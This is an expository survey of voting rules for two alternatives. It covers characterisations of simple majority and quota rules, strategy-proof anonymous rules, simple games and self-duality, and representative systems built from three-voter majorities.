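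Cancellation almost implies anonymity. Suppose Ann supports the first alternative while Bob and Carol abstain. If Bob now votes for it and Carol against, the result doesn't change, by cancellation. Nor does it change if Ann and Carol then both abstain, which leaves Bob as the supporter in Ann's place. This argument needs a second abstainer, so it fails only when all but one of the voters are on the same side and the remaining voter abstains.

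Llamazares can therefore leave out anonymity when characterising the rule for a particular k from 1 to n − 2. That rule is the only one that is neutral, monotone, cancellative and k-Pareto. Under a k-Pareto rule, an alternative that nobody votes against always wins with more than k votes, but not always with exactly k.

Strong Pareto, the case k = 0, requires an alternative with at least one supporter and no opponents to win. It cannot replace positive responsiveness in May's theorem, because Pareto majority is anonymous, neutral, monotone and strongly Pareto but gives a tie at 40–30. Simple majority is the only rule that satisfies both strong Pareto and cancellation and gives a tie when everybody abstains. This result needs neither anonymity nor monotonicity. When there are three or more alternatives, transitive group preferences can play a similar role to cancellation. If the set of allowed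 profiles is rich enough, a neutral rule with transitive group preferences satisfies strong Pareto exactly when it is positively responsive.

### Stability and the number of ties

A second characterisation by Llamazares is motivated by the concern that a few voters could reverse a decision by changing their minds. He calls a rule q-stable if q voters can never turn a win for one alternative into a win for the other by changing their votes, but q + 1 voters sometimes can. A difference-of-votes rule that requires a lead of more than k is k-stable. For k from 0 to n − 2, it is also the most decisive of the anonymous, neutral, monotone and k-stable rules, meaning that whenever any of them selects a winner, the difference-of-votes rule selects the same one.

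A committee of 100 that requires 67 votes to win has a 33-stable rule, because 34 members must change sides to turn 67–33 into 33–67. Requiring a lead of more than 33 votes gives the same protection with fewer ties. Any alternative with 67 votes leads by at least 34, so it wins under both rules, but one that leads 50–10 with 40 abstentions wins only under the second. A committee that wants only stability therefore has no reason to require the votes of two thirds of its members, but it may also want a minimum number of supporters, which a lead alone does not guarantee.

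Llamazares also shows that, without any stability condition, simple majority is the most decisive anonymous, neutral and monotone rule. He proved this more than a decade before Horan and colleagues published the same result.

### Abstaining and voting against

In *Some further characterizations for the forgotten voting rules* (2007), Nicolas Houy replaced cancellation with decisiveness equivalence. This condition says that when some members abstain and others oppose the first alternative, an abstainer can improve that alternative's result by voting for it if and only if an opponent can do so by abstaining. The difference-of-votes rules are the only ones that satisfy this along with anonymity, neutrality, monotonicity and weak Pareto. If a win requires a lead of more than 10 votes, for example, 40–30 is a tie, and both 41–30 and 40–29 are wins.

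Houy (2007), in *A new characterization of absolute qualified majority voting*, replaces this condition with a near reversal, decisiveness non-equivalence, under which an abstainer and an opponent can never both have this power in the same profile. Absolute majority satisfies it. With 50 votes to 30 and 20 abstentions, for example, an abstainer who votes for the first alternative gives it the 51st vote it needs, but an opponent who abstains changes nothing. Together with the same four other conditions, non-equivalence characterises the rules with a fixed quota of more than half of all members. The range of quotas printed in Houy's theorem leaves out absolute majority when n is odd, although that rule meets all five conditions.

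Unanimity is the only rule in both families, and with three or more voters some rules, such as Pareto majority, belong to neither. Houy interprets equivalence as equal treatment of people who vote and people who abstain. Anonymity does not cover this, since it only requires that the result stay the same when voters swap votes. It is less clear that a group should want this equal treatment, because a body whose members have a duty to attend may deliberately let abstentions count against a proposal.

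Bubboloni and Gori (2015) report in *Anonymous and neutral majority rules* that Göksel Aşan and Remzi Sanver found another characterisation of the fixed quotas, using anonymity, neutrality and Maskin monotonicity. For two alternatives, Maskin monotonicity requires that an alternative that wins or ties must still win or tie as long as no additional voter comes to prefer the other. Simple majority violates this condition. Suppose an alternative wins 40–30. If 15 of its supporters become indifferent, it loses 25–30, although no additional voter prefers the other alternative.

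### Yes-or-no results and levels of approval

Many bodies allow abstention but never declare a tie, because a motion either passes or fails. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover modelled such bodies in 1997 as ternary voting games, which assign "yes" or "no" to every division of the voters into supporters, abstainers and opponents. Josep Freixas and William Zwicker generalised the model in 2003 to any number of ordered levels of approval and any number of ordered results. A rule with only two results cannot be neutral when voters may abstain, since it can never produce a tie.

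Freixas and Zwicker showed in 2009 that a quota for each turnout again completely describes an anonymous rule with three levels of approval and a yes-or-no result. The counting argument above also applies, except that quotas no longer have to exceed half the turnout. The motion either passes or fails if nobody votes, and each additional voter then leaves the quota unchanged or raises it by one. This gives 2ⁿ⁺¹ monotone rules, including the two under which the motion always passes or always fails. For five voters, there are 64 such rules, compared with seven for two levels of approval and 2,431 for four. Anonymity restricts a rule much less when ballots offer more levels, because it no longer reduces a profile to a single number.

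May's theorem extends to several levels of approval, but only with a stronger condition than anonymity. In *An extension and an alternative characterization of May's theorem*, Freixas and Pons let both votes and results range over the whole numbers from −j to j. Their j-majority rule rounds the average vote away from zero to a whole number. When j = 1, the rule is simple majority. On a scale from −2 to 2, votes of 2, 1 and −1 average 2/3, so the result is 1.

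The only rule that satisfies neutrality, monotonicity, balancedness and extended tie-breaking is j-majority. Balancedness requires the result to stay the same if one voter moves up a level and another moves down a level. Extended tie-breaking applies when everybody casts the same vote, and that vote is zero or higher but below the maximum. It requires the result to rise if one voter then moves up a level.

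Neutrality, monotonicity and extended tie-breaking together imply that the result rises each time the unanimous vote goes up by one, from −j to j. There are as many possible results as unanimous profiles, so when everybody votes a, the result is a. Balancedness means that the result depends only on the sum of the votes. If the average vote is above a − 1 and at most a, some profile with the same sum contains only votes of a − 1 and a. Its result is above a − 1 by extended tie-breaking and at most a by monotonicity, so it is a.

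Anonymity cannot replace balancedness in this theorem. Freixas and Pons show that, with two voters and a scale from −2 to 2, three rules satisfy anonymity and the other three conditions. Votes of 2 and −1 produce 0 under one rule, 1 under another and 2 under the third. All three rules also satisfy a version of cancellation, so adding that condition would not single out one rule either.

Their theorem also keeps the most demanding part of May's theorem. If 99 of 100 members vote 1 and one votes 2, the average is 1.01 and the result is 2, the highest level of support, even though only one member chose it.

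Requiring a minimum lead can reduce this sensitivity. In *Preference intensities and majority decisions based on difference of support between alternatives*, García-Lapresta and Llamazares let each voter choose any number from 0 to 1, where 1 is full preference for the first alternative and ½ is indifference. An alternative wins if its total support exceeds the other's by more than k or, in a second version, by at least k. These are the only rules that satisfy neutrality, monotonicity, weak Pareto and a stronger form of cancellation, under which one voter can gain any amount of support that another loses without changing the result. Because this allows support to move between any two voters, anonymity follows from cancellation and need not be assumed separately.

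Such a rule can overrule a majority even when k = 0. If five voters choose 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 and 0, three of them prefer the first alternative, but the second wins by 2.8 to 2.2. The three could make the first alternative win by exaggerating their preferences to 1.

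## Which anonymous rules give no voter a reason to misreport?

Voters who can grade their preferences may gain by exaggerating them, as the last example showed. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preference, however the others vote. With two alternatives and no grades, many anonymous rules are strategy-proof. Basile, Rao and Rao (2020), in *Anonymous, non-manipulable, binary social choice*, describe all the resolute ones, including those that let voters be indifferent.

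### Why two alternatives are different

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if voters can submit any ranking, the rule always selects a single winner, and at least three alternatives can win, then the rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship. With two or more voters, an anonymous rule cannot be a dictatorship, so no anonymous rule of this kind is strategy-proof.

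For example, suppose nine voters each name one alternative, the one with the most votes wins, and A wins any tie. Four voters name A, four name B and the ninth names C, so A wins. If the ninth voter likes C best but prefers B to A, that voter gains by naming B instead, because C cannot win and B then beats A 5–4.

With two alternatives and strict ballots, a voter who prefers the first alternative can misreport only by voting for the second. This helps only if the first alternative loses when the voter supports it and wins when the voter opposes it. Monotonicity excludes exactly these cases, so a resolute rule on strict ballots is strategy-proof if and only if it is monotone. The odd-or-even rule is not strategy-proof. With three voters, the first alternative loses with two supporters but wins if one of them votes against it. Monotone rules with ties are also strategy-proof, provided that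 every voter ranks a tie between a win and a loss.

A rule is group strategy-proof if no group can misreport together so that at least one member gains and none loses. With strict ballots, this condition is equivalent to strategy-proofness. Every voter prefers one alternative, so a group that changes the result without hurting any member must contain only voters who prefer the new winner. They could misreport only by taking votes away from it, and under a monotone rule that cannot make it win.

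### Every quota is strategy-proof

On strict ballots, if the first alternative wins with k supporters, it also wins with any larger number under an anonymous and monotone rule. The smallest winning number, or quota, therefore determines the rule. With n voters, the quota can be any whole number from 0, where the first alternative always wins, to n + 1, where it never does, so there are n + 2 rules. Basile and colleagues credit this result to a 1983 book by Hervé Moulin.

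With five voters, 2⁶ = 64 resolute rules are anonymous, and only seven of them are strategy-proof. If the first alternative needs k votes, the second wins when the first has at most k − 1, so the second needs n + 1 − k:

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes the first alternative needs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Votes the second alternative needs | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

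Strategy-proofness alone is therefore a weak argument for majority rule. A rule that lets one supporter outvote four opponents is also strategy-proof, as are the two constant rules, under which no vote affects the outcome.

Adding neutrality requires both alternatives to have the same quota, so k = n + 1 − k, which gives k = (n + 1)/2. If n is odd, only simple majority is left. If n is even, no rule is left, because (n + 1)/2 is not a whole number and an equal division of votes forces a tie. For an odd number of voters with strict ballots, resoluteness and strategy-proofness can therefore replace positive responsiveness in May's theorem. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin have also used strategy-proofness to characterise majority rule with three or more alternatives.

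### When voters may be indifferent

Suppose voters may be indifferent but the rule must still select a winner. Indifferent voters cannot gain by misreporting, since they do not care about the result. Everyone else can now misreport in two ways, by feigning indifference or by voting for the other alternative.

Lahiri and Pramanik (2017), in *On Strategy-proof Social Choice between Two Alternatives*, show that a rule gives no voter a reason to misreport if no voter can ever gain by feigning indifference. Suppose Ann prefers the first alternative and could gain by voting for the second, because the first wins if she votes against it and loses if she votes for it. If the first would also win when she feigns indifference, she can gain that way. If it would lose, a voter in her place who preferred the second alternative could gain by feigning indifference.

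Strategy-proofness is therefore still equivalent to monotonicity. The anonymous strategy-proof rules are the yes-or-no rules that Freixas and Zwicker described by a quota for each turnout. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ of these rules.

Basile and colleagues reach the same number with a different description, which extends the quota rules for strict ballots. Under a quota of k, the first alternative needs k votes and the second needs n + 1 − k. When some voters are indifferent, both can fall short. The rule then applies other quotas from a fixed list, in order, until one alternative has enough votes. The last quota in the list is 0 or n + 1, which always produces a winner.

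In their example, 11 voters choose between a change, the first alternative, and the status quo. The quotas are 5, 2 and 12:

1. The change wins with at least 5 votes, and the status quo wins with at least 7.
2. If neither has enough, the change wins with at least 2 votes, and the status quo with at least 10.
3. If there is still no winner, the status quo wins.

With 4 votes for the change and 7 against, the status quo wins. If one opponent abstains, neither side meets the first requirement and the change wins, although only 4 voters support it and 6 oppose it. This is consistent with strategy-proofness because, by abstaining, the opponent only helped the side they voted against before.

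Simple majority with ties going to the second alternative also fits this description. For three voters, the list is 2, 3, 1, 4. In a 1–0 vote, neither alternative has the two votes it needs under the first quota. Under the second quota, the first alternative needs three votes and the second needs one, so there is again no winner. Under the third quota, the first alternative needs only one vote, so it wins. In a 1–1 vote, the second alternative wins under the second quota, because it needs only one vote there.

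The quotas in both lists alternate between the two sides of the first quota and move further from it each time. Every list reduces to one of this form, because a quota between two earlier ones never decides an outcome that they left open. The first alternative could meet such a quota only if it had already met the lower of the two, and the second only if it had already won under the higher one. Basile and colleagues prove that every non-constant rule has exactly one such reduced list.

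It follows that there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ such rules. Suppose the second alternative wins when everybody is indifferent, so the list ends in n + 1. Any set of quotas from 1 to n can come before it, and the set determines their order. The smallest comes right before n + 1, the largest before that, then the second smallest, and so on. There are 2ⁿ such sets, including the empty one, so 2ⁿ lists end in n + 1. Another 2ⁿ end in 0.

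With one voter, this gives four rules. Two are constant, with the lists 0 and 2. The other two follow the voter's preference and differ only when the voter is indifferent, in which case the first alternative wins under the list 1, 0 and the second wins under the list 1, 2.

### Rows, columns and weakest wins

Basile, Rao and Rao (2020), in *Geometry of anonymous binary social choices that are strategy-proof*, represent the same rules as pictures. Each possible vote count p–q is a point, with the number of supporters p on the horizontal axis and the number of opponents q on the vertical axis. Since p + q is at most n, the points form a triangle. By monotonicity, if the first alternative wins at a point, it also wins at every point to the right or below.

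The bottom left corner is 0–0, where everybody is indifferent. If the first alternative wins there, it wins along the whole bottom row. If the second wins there, it wins all the way up the left column. Removing that row or column leaves a smaller triangle, whose corner determines the next row or column in the same way. No points are left after n + 1 steps, and each step has two possibilities, so there are again 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules.

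Basile and colleagues record a rule as a list of counts, first of consecutive rows, then of consecutive columns, then of rows again. The counts add up to n + 1, and a leading 0 means a column comes first. Their printed theorem leaves out the lists for the two constant rules, but its proof covers them.

With two voters, the bottom row contains 0–0, 1–0 and 2–0, the next row contains 0–1 and 1–1, and the top row contains only 0–2. For simple majority with ties going to the first alternative, the list is 1, 1, 1. The first alternative wins along the bottom row and at 1–1, and the second wins at 0–1 and 0–2. The table gives all eight rules.

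| The first alternative wins | Quotas | Rows and columns | Its weakest wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | 0 | 3 | 0–2 |
| unless both oppose it | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 0–1 |
| if nobody opposes it | 2, 0 | 1, 2 | 0–0 |
| by majority or in a tie | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0–0 and 1–1 |
| by majority only | 2, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1–0 |
| if anybody supports it | 1, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 1–1 |
| only if both support it | 2, 3 | 0, 2, 1 | 2–0 |
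| never | 3 | 0, 3 | none |

The last column gives a third description, based on weakest wins. A weakest win is a count at which the first alternative wins, but any loss of support would make it lose. If a rule has two weakest wins, one must have both more supporters and more opponents than the other, as 1–1 has compared with 0–0. Otherwise one count would be better for the first alternative, and that count would not be a weakest win. A rule's weakest wins therefore form an antichain, a set in which no member ranks above another.

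Conversely, any antichain of counts defines a strategy-proof rule, under which the first alternative wins at those counts and all better ones. The anonymous strategy-proof rules therefore correspond exactly to the antichains in the triangle. There are C(n + 2, 2j) antichains with j members, so there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules in total. For two voters, there are 1 + 6 + 1 = 8.

The correspondence also holds without anonymity if whole profiles replace counts. With two voters who may each be indifferent, there are nine profiles and therefore 2⁹ = 512 resolute rules. Only 20 of these are strategy-proof, including the eight in the table.

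### Committees that depend on who is indifferent

When anonymity is not required, economists usually describe strategy-proof rules in terms of committees. A committee is a list of coalitions that is closed under adding members, and the first alternative wins if its supporters form a coalition on the list. On strict ballots, every non-constant strategy-proof rule has this form, called voting by committees. If the rule is also neutral, then for every coalition, the list contains either it or its complement, but not both. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou (2026), in *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice*, call the neutral strategy-proof rules M-winning coalition rules and also credit their characterisation to Moulin.

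When voters may be indifferent, one committee is not enough. Larsson and Svensson (2006), in *Strategy-proof voting on the full preference domain*, introduced extended committees, which provide a separate committee for each set of voters who have a preference. A tie-breaker decides if nobody has one. Two conditions connect the committees:

- If a coalition can make the first alternative win, it must still be able to do so when an opponent becomes indifferent.
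- If a coalition cannot make it win, the coalition must still be unable to do so when one of its members becomes indifferent.

One example is a rule under which the first voter decides, or the second if the first is indifferent, and so on. A coalition wins exactly when it contains the first voter in the order who has a preference.

Lahiri and Pramanik explain that extended committees describe all the strategy-proof rules that satisfy strong Pareto, under which an alternative wins if at least one voter prefers it and none prefers the other. On strict ballots, every strategy-proof rule that is not constant satisfies strong Pareto. When voters can be indifferent, such a rule may not. For example, a rule that elects the first alternative only if it leads by at least ten votes is strategy-proof, but it elects the second when nine voters prefer the first and the rest are indifferent.

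Lahiri and Pramanik replace strong Pareto with the weaker requirement that the rule be onto, meaning that each alternative can win. They doubt that a few voters should decide when most are indifferent, noting that Indian voters can choose "none of the above". But letting the few decide does not harm voters who really are indifferent. The argument is stronger if a vote for "none of the above" expresses a wish to keep the status quo, but a voter with that wish is not indifferent.

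They admit that their general description of onto rules is complicated, but anonymity simplifies it. An onto, anonymous and strategy-proof rule has a default alternative, which wins whenever at least r voters are indifferent. At each higher turnout, the first alternative wins if it meets a quota, which either stays the same or rises by one with each additional vote. The default determines the first of the r quotas, so there are 2ʳ⁻¹ possible sequences. Summing over r from 1 to n and over both defaults gives 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 rules, which are all the anonymous strategy-proof rules except the two constant ones.

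The equal totals show that each rule has exactly one such sequence, contrary to Basile and colleagues' objection that a rule can have several. Their other objection, that the sequences are long, is correct. Their example with 11 voters needs ten turnout quotas (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5), while their own list has only three numbers.

The rules that satisfy strong Pareto are those with r = n, where the default wins automatically only if everybody is indifferent. There are 2ⁿ of them, half of all the anonymous strategy-proof rules. Basile, Rao and Rao also represent these efficient rules and the strategy-proof rules that are not anonymous in *Anonymous, non-manipulable binary social choice* (2022).

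### Groups and neutrality when voters may be indifferent

Indifference makes group strategy-proofness much more demanding, because an indifferent voter can misreport to help someone else without being worse off. Suppose five voters use simple majority, with ties going to the second alternative. Two prefer the first alternative, one prefers the second, and two are indifferent. If one of the indifferent voters votes for the second alternative, the vote is tied 2–2 and the second wins instead of the first. This benefits the voter who prefers the second alternative and leaves the voter who misreported no worse off.

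Vikram Manjunath showed in 2012 that, with three or more voters, only four non-constant rules are group strategy-proof. Under each of them, an alternative wins if it has supporters and no opponents, and one fixed alternative wins whenever both have supporters. Each rule also fixes a winner for when everybody is indifferent. One supporter of the favoured alternative can therefore defeat 99 opponents, which is a serious drawback to accept in order to prevent misreports by people who have no stake in the result.

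No resolute rule can be fully neutral here, because neutrality forces a tie when every voter is indifferent. A rule can still be neutral whenever the two sides are unequal in number. If it is also anonymous and strategy-proof, it must follow the majority in those cases, by the same vote-switching argument that excluded wins for the smaller side under monotone rules with ties. The winner at each equal division can be chosen separately. With five voters, for example, the second alternative could win at 0–0 and the first at 1–1 and 2–2. Any combination is monotone, because no equal division is better for either alternative than another. This gives eight of the 64 anonymous strategy-proof rules for five voters, and 2^(⌊n/2⌋+1) rules for n voters.

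## How can a voting rule be described by its winning coalitions?

The committees that describe strategy-proof rules on strict ballots are what game theorists call simple games. A simple game consists of a set of voters and a list of winning coalitions. A winning coalition still wins if it gains members, and any coalition not on the list loses.

Lloyd Shapley outlined the theory of these games in *Simple games* (1962), using the example of parliaments, where coalitions are "either all-powerful or ineffectual". His earlier memorandum of the same title (1954) contains a table of all the games with up to four players. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had used a narrower definition in 1944 (Valentiner and Volić, *The Topology of Simple Games*, 2025). They were studying zero-sum games, in which one side wins what the other loses, so exactly one of two opposing coalitions had to win.

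Some definitions of a simple game, including the one in *The Complexity of Testing Properties of Simple Games* (Freixas, Molinero and colleagues, 2018), also require that the coalition of all voters wins and the empty coalition loses. Dropping this requirement adds two games, one in which every coalition wins and one in which none does, which correspond to the two constant rules.

### Proper, strong and dual games

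Suppose a firm has two departments with two managers each, a and b in one and c and d in the other. A proposal passes if at least one manager from each department supports it. The winning coalitions are those with a member in each department.

The complement of a coalition is the set of all voters outside it. A game is proper if the complement of every winning coalition loses, and strong if the complement of every losing coalition wins. The firm's game is not proper, because {a, c} and its complement {b, d} both win, and it is not strong, because {a, b} and its complement {c, d} both lose.

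Every game has a dual, in which a coalition wins if its complement loses in the original game. The winning coalitions in the dual are therefore those that can stop a proposal in the original game. In the firm, these are the coalitions that contain both managers of a department.

A game is self-dual if it equals its own dual, which means that exactly one of any coalition and its complement wins. Equivalently, the game is both proper and strong. *The Inverse Problem for Power Distributions in Committees* (Kurz, 2014) lists "constant-sum" and "decisive" as other names for the property.

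Freixas and colleagues suggest thinking of an improper game as having too many winning coalitions and of a game that is not strong as having too few. A self-dual game has exactly 2ⁿ⁻¹ winning coalitions, half of all coalitions. Any two winning coalitions in a self-dual game share a member. If winning coalitions S and T had no member in common, the complement of S would contain T and would also win, which self-duality rules out.

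Conversely, any list of 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions in which every two overlap is a self-dual game. The list can't contain both a coalition and its complement, so it contains exactly one of each such pair. It is also closed under adding members. If S were on the list and a larger coalition T containing S were not, the complement of T would be on the list but wouldn't overlap S. With two alternatives, only overlaps between pairs of coalitions matter. With three or more, the Nakamura number also matters, which is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member common to all of them.

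### From voting rules to games

If a rule is not neutral, the two alternatives may need different coalitions to win. With strict ballots, a monotone rule therefore has two lists of winning coalitions, W₁ for the first alternative and W₂ for the second. An alternative wins if its supporters form a coalition on its list, and the alternatives tie if neither group of supporters does. The lists must be such that both alternatives can never win at once. Each condition on the rule has a counterpart in the lists.

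**Monotonicity** holds exactly when both lists are simple games. If a rule is monotone, a coalition that makes an alternative win still does so when it gains members, so both lists are closed under adding members. Conversely, suppose both lists are closed and the first alternative gains a supporter. The first alternative still wins if it was winning before, and the second cannot start to win with fewer supporters.

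**Resoluteness** requires the second alternative to win whenever the first does not. A coalition is then on W₂ exactly when its complement is not on W₁, so W₂ is the dual of W₁. One list therefore determines the rule, and monotone resolute rules correspond one-to-one to simple games.

**Neutrality** means that W₁ = W₂, because reversing every vote gives each alternative the other's supporters. The game is then proper, meaning that a coalition and its complement can't both be on this common list, since both alternatives would win. Conversely, any proper game defines a neutral monotone rule, with a tie whenever neither side is a winning coalition. If the rule is also resolute, the list must equal its own dual.

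**Anonymity** means that only the size of a coalition matters, because an anonymous result depends only on the vote counts.

| Rule on strict ballots | Game |
|---|---|
| Monotone, resolute | Simple game |
| Monotone, resolute, neutral | Self-dual game |
| Monotone, neutral, ties allowed | Proper game |
| Any of these, and anonymous | The same kind of game, with only size counting |

A committee has two chairs and four ordinary members. If the chairs agree, they decide. If they disagree, a chair wins with the support of at least three ordinary members. This game is proper but not self-dual, although Valentiner and Volić present it as self-dual. When the chairs disagree and the ordinary members divide 2–2, neither side is a winning coalition, so the corresponding neutral rule returns a tie.

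The table also gives a short proof that simple majority is the only anonymous self-dual game when n is odd. If the smaller of two complementary coalitions won, every coalition of its size would win by anonymity. The larger one contains such a coalition, so it would win too, but self-duality allows only one of the two to win. If n is even, no anonymous game is self-dual, because two complementary coalitions of size n/2 must either both win or both lose.

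### Neutral rules that are not anonymous

Without anonymity, self-dual games exist for every number of voters. Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026) show in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* that for two voters the only self-dual games are dictatorships. If the two voters disagree, one of them, say a, gets their choice. By neutrality, a also wins when both voters switch sides, and by monotonicity, a's choice still wins when the other voter agrees.

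| Voters | Neutral, resolute rules | Of these, monotone | Monotone and anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 256 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 65,536 | 81 | 1 |

The four monotone rules for three voters are the three dictatorships and simple majority. With four voters there are twelve monotone rules. Four are dictatorships, and in another four, three voters decide by majority and the fourth has no influence. The remaining four are the same rule with the voters' roles exchanged.

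In this four-voter rule, voter a wins with any one other voter, and b, c and d win together. The minimal winning coalitions are therefore {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, c, d}. The three coalitions of three that contain a and the coalition of all four also win, so eight of the 16 coalitions are winning. The game is self-dual because a's side wins if anyone joins a, and b, c and d win if they all oppose a.

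The rule is simple majority with voter a breaking ties. In a 3–1 vote the three always win, and in a 2–2 vote the side with a wins. The rule violates anonymity only in 2–2 votes, where {a, b} wins but {c, d} loses. Letting a fixed voter decide whenever any neutral monotone rule returns a tie likewise makes that rule resolute and keeps it neutral and monotone.

The nine-voter rule divides the voters into three districts of three. Each district decides by majority, and the alternative that wins at least two districts wins the election. A coalition wins if it has at least two members in at least two districts, so the first alternative can win with four votes to five if it has two supporters in each of two districts and none in the third.

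There are 27 winning coalitions of four voters, because there are three ways to choose the two districts and three ways to choose a pair in each. Either alternative can win with such a coalition, so the side with fewer votes wins in 54 of the 512 profiles, or about 10.5%. The rule is neutral and monotone but not anonymous, because four votes win only if there are two in each of two districts. Every voter still has the same role in the rule, a form of equality that anonymity alone does not capture.

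### Do majority votes generate every neutral rule?

Both rules use majority voting, although neither is simple majority. The nine-voter rule takes a majority of majorities, and the four-voter rule gives one voter extra influence. This raises the question of whether every neutral monotone rule can be built by combining majority votes.

Combining decisions does not always preserve neutrality. A legislature in which both houses must approve a bill favours the status quo, even if each house uses simple majority. In the dual game, opposition in either house is enough to stop the bill. *Voting Procedures* (Brams and Fishburn, 2002) gives the example of a legislature with three houses, in which each house decides by majority and a majority of the houses decides the result. This system is neutral, because reversing every vote reverses the decision of each house and therefore the final result.

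Murakami's *Formal Structure of Majority Decision* (1966) extended May's question from direct democracy to such representative systems. A representative system is a hierarchy of councils, each of which decides by simple majority. The members of a council may be individual voters or lower councils, and a voter or council may have several seats, in one council or in different ones. For example, if a has two seats in a five-seat council and b, c and d have one each, the council follows the four-voter rule.

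With strict ballots, every monotone, neutral and resolute rule can be built from councils of three that decide by majority. Equivalently, every self-dual game is a composition of the function maj(x, y, z), which returns the majority of its three arguments. This result follows from the logician Emil Post's classification of two-valued functions, published in 1941. Bernard Monjardet proved it again in the 1970s using lattice theory, in which a three-voter majority is the median of three elements.

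For the four-voter rule, two majority votes are enough:

f(a, b, c, d) = maj(a, b, maj(a, c, d)).

If b agrees with a, they have two of the three votes in the outer council and win. If b opposes a, the inner council decides. If c or d supports a, the inner council does too, and a's side wins. Otherwise b, c and d are united and win. These are exactly the winning coalitions of the four-voter rule. Giving voter a a seat in both councils is essential, because two councils of three would otherwise have room for five voters, not four.

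### Why three-voter majorities are enough

*A New Proof of Monjardet's Median Theorem* (Loeb, 2017) gives an elementary proof by reducing the number of voters who matter. Suppose the votes of x, y and z can all affect the result. If x instead copies y's vote, we get a new rule in which x's own opinion has no effect. We get a second rule if y copies z, and a third if z copies x. The original rule is the majority of these three.

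If x, y and z all vote the same way, copying changes nothing, so all three new rules give the original result. Otherwise one of them is alone. Suppose x supports the first alternative while y and z oppose it:

- When y copies z, no vote changes, and the result is the original one.
- When x copies y, the first alternative loses a supporter, so its result is the same or worse.
- When z copies x, the first alternative gains a supporter, so its result is the same or better.

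The original result lies between the other two, so it is the majority of the three. The argument is the same if y or z is alone. Loeb verifies the equality by counting winning coalitions, but monotonicity is enough to prove it.

Each new rule is still monotone, neutral and resolute, and at least one fewer voter matters in it. Repeating the step eventually leaves rules in which at most two voters matter, and these are dictatorships. The original rule is therefore a hierarchy of three-voter majorities with individual voters at the bottom. Applied to b, c and d in the four-voter rule, the step gives

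f(a, b, c, d) = maj(maj(a, c, d), maj(a, b, d), maj(a, b, c)),

which is correct but uses four majority votes where two are enough.

Loeb has another proof, based on games in which players take turns and one of them wins. A coalition can force a win if its members can together ensure that one of them wins. The proof starts with a list of all the winning coalitions of any given self-dual game. Each voter in turn crosses out all but one of the remaining coalitions they belong to. Any two winning coalitions share a member, who crosses out at least one of them if both are still on the list, so only one coalition is left at the end, and its first member wins.

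The members of a winning coalition can force a win by always keeping it, because nobody outside the coalition can cross it out. A losing coalition can't force a win, because its complement can force one. The coalitions that can force a win are therefore exactly the winning coalitions of the original game.

A move in such a game is also a three-voter majority. Suppose a chooses between two ways of continuing. A coalition that includes a must be able to win in at least one of them, while a coalition without a must be able to win in both. This is the majority of a and the two continuations. Choices among more than two options can be split into several such moves. Every self-dual game can therefore be built from councils of three in which at least one member is an individual voter. This restriction can require more levels. For example, the nine-voter rule needs three levels instead of two.

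Monotonicity is necessary here, since majority votes cannot produce a rule such as minority rule, in which extra support hurts. Neutrality is also necessary unless some seats have fixed votes. If one seat in a council of three always votes against a proposal, the proposal passes only if the other two both support it, whereas if that seat always votes in favour, support from either of the others is enough. With both kinds of fixed seat, councils of three can produce every monotone resolute rule. Loeb also states this result, although the printed proof swaps the two kinds of seat.

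### What changes when voters may abstain

A single list of coalitions does not describe simple majority once voters may abstain. Among five voters, a lone supporter wins if the other four abstain but loses if they vote against. Ferejohn and Fishburn (1977), in *Representations of Binary Decision Rules by Generalized Decisiveness Structures*, therefore list ordered pairs of coalitions, supporters first and opponents second. Simple majority corresponds to all the pairs in which supporters outnumber opponents.

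For a neutral rule, a single list of winning coalitions is enough if a coalition that wins against one set of opponents would also win against any other, as with absolute majority. Any two coalitions on the list must share a member, which for monotone rules again means that the game is proper.

When voters can abstain, councils can tie, and a tie counts as an abstention in the council above. Every representative system is still monotone and neutral, and it selects any alternative that everybody votes for. But with abstention, some rules with these properties are not representative systems. Fishburn (1971), in *The Theory of Representative Majority Decision*, and Fine (1972), in *Some Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Representative Decision on Two Alternatives*, found exact conditions for a rule to be a representative system.

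Pareto majority shows why an additional condition is necessary. With three voters, it returns a tie at each of these profiles, because neither alternative is unopposed:

- d¹ = (1, 1, −1)
- d² = (1, −1, 1)
- d³ = (−1, 1, 1)

Suppose some hierarchy of councils gave these results, and let g be the decision of one member of the top council. The profile d¹ is at least as good for the first alternative as the reverse of d², which is (−1, 1, −1). Since g is monotone and neutral, g(d¹) ≥ −g(d²), so g(d¹) + g(d²) is at least 0 for every member. But the top council ties at both profiles, so these sums total 0 across its members. Each sum is therefore 0, so g(d¹) = −g(d²).

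The same reasoning gives g(d²) = −g(d³) and g(d³) = −g(d¹). Combining the equations gives g(d¹) = −g(d¹), so g is 0 at all three profiles. Every member of the top council therefore abstains or ties at all three. The same argument applies to the members of each lower council, down to the individual voters. But no voter abstains at any of the three profiles, so no such hierarchy exists.

The missing condition, which Brams and Fishburn call the dual partition condition, rules out ties of this kind for circles of any odd length. Take an odd number m of profiles with

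d¹ ≥ −d², d² ≥ −d³, …, dᵐ ≥ −d¹,

and suppose that some voter who can affect the result supports the first alternative in more of these profiles than they oppose it. The first alternative must then win at one of the profiles or more. A rule is a representative system if and only if it satisfies this condition, is monotone and neutral, and selects any alternative that everybody votes for.

For m = 1, the inequality means that nobody opposes the first alternative. The condition then requires that alternative to win if it has at least one supporter whose vote can matter. Absolute majority fails this requirement when there are three or more voters, because one supporter and no opponents give a tie. Pareto majority meets it and fails only at m = 3.

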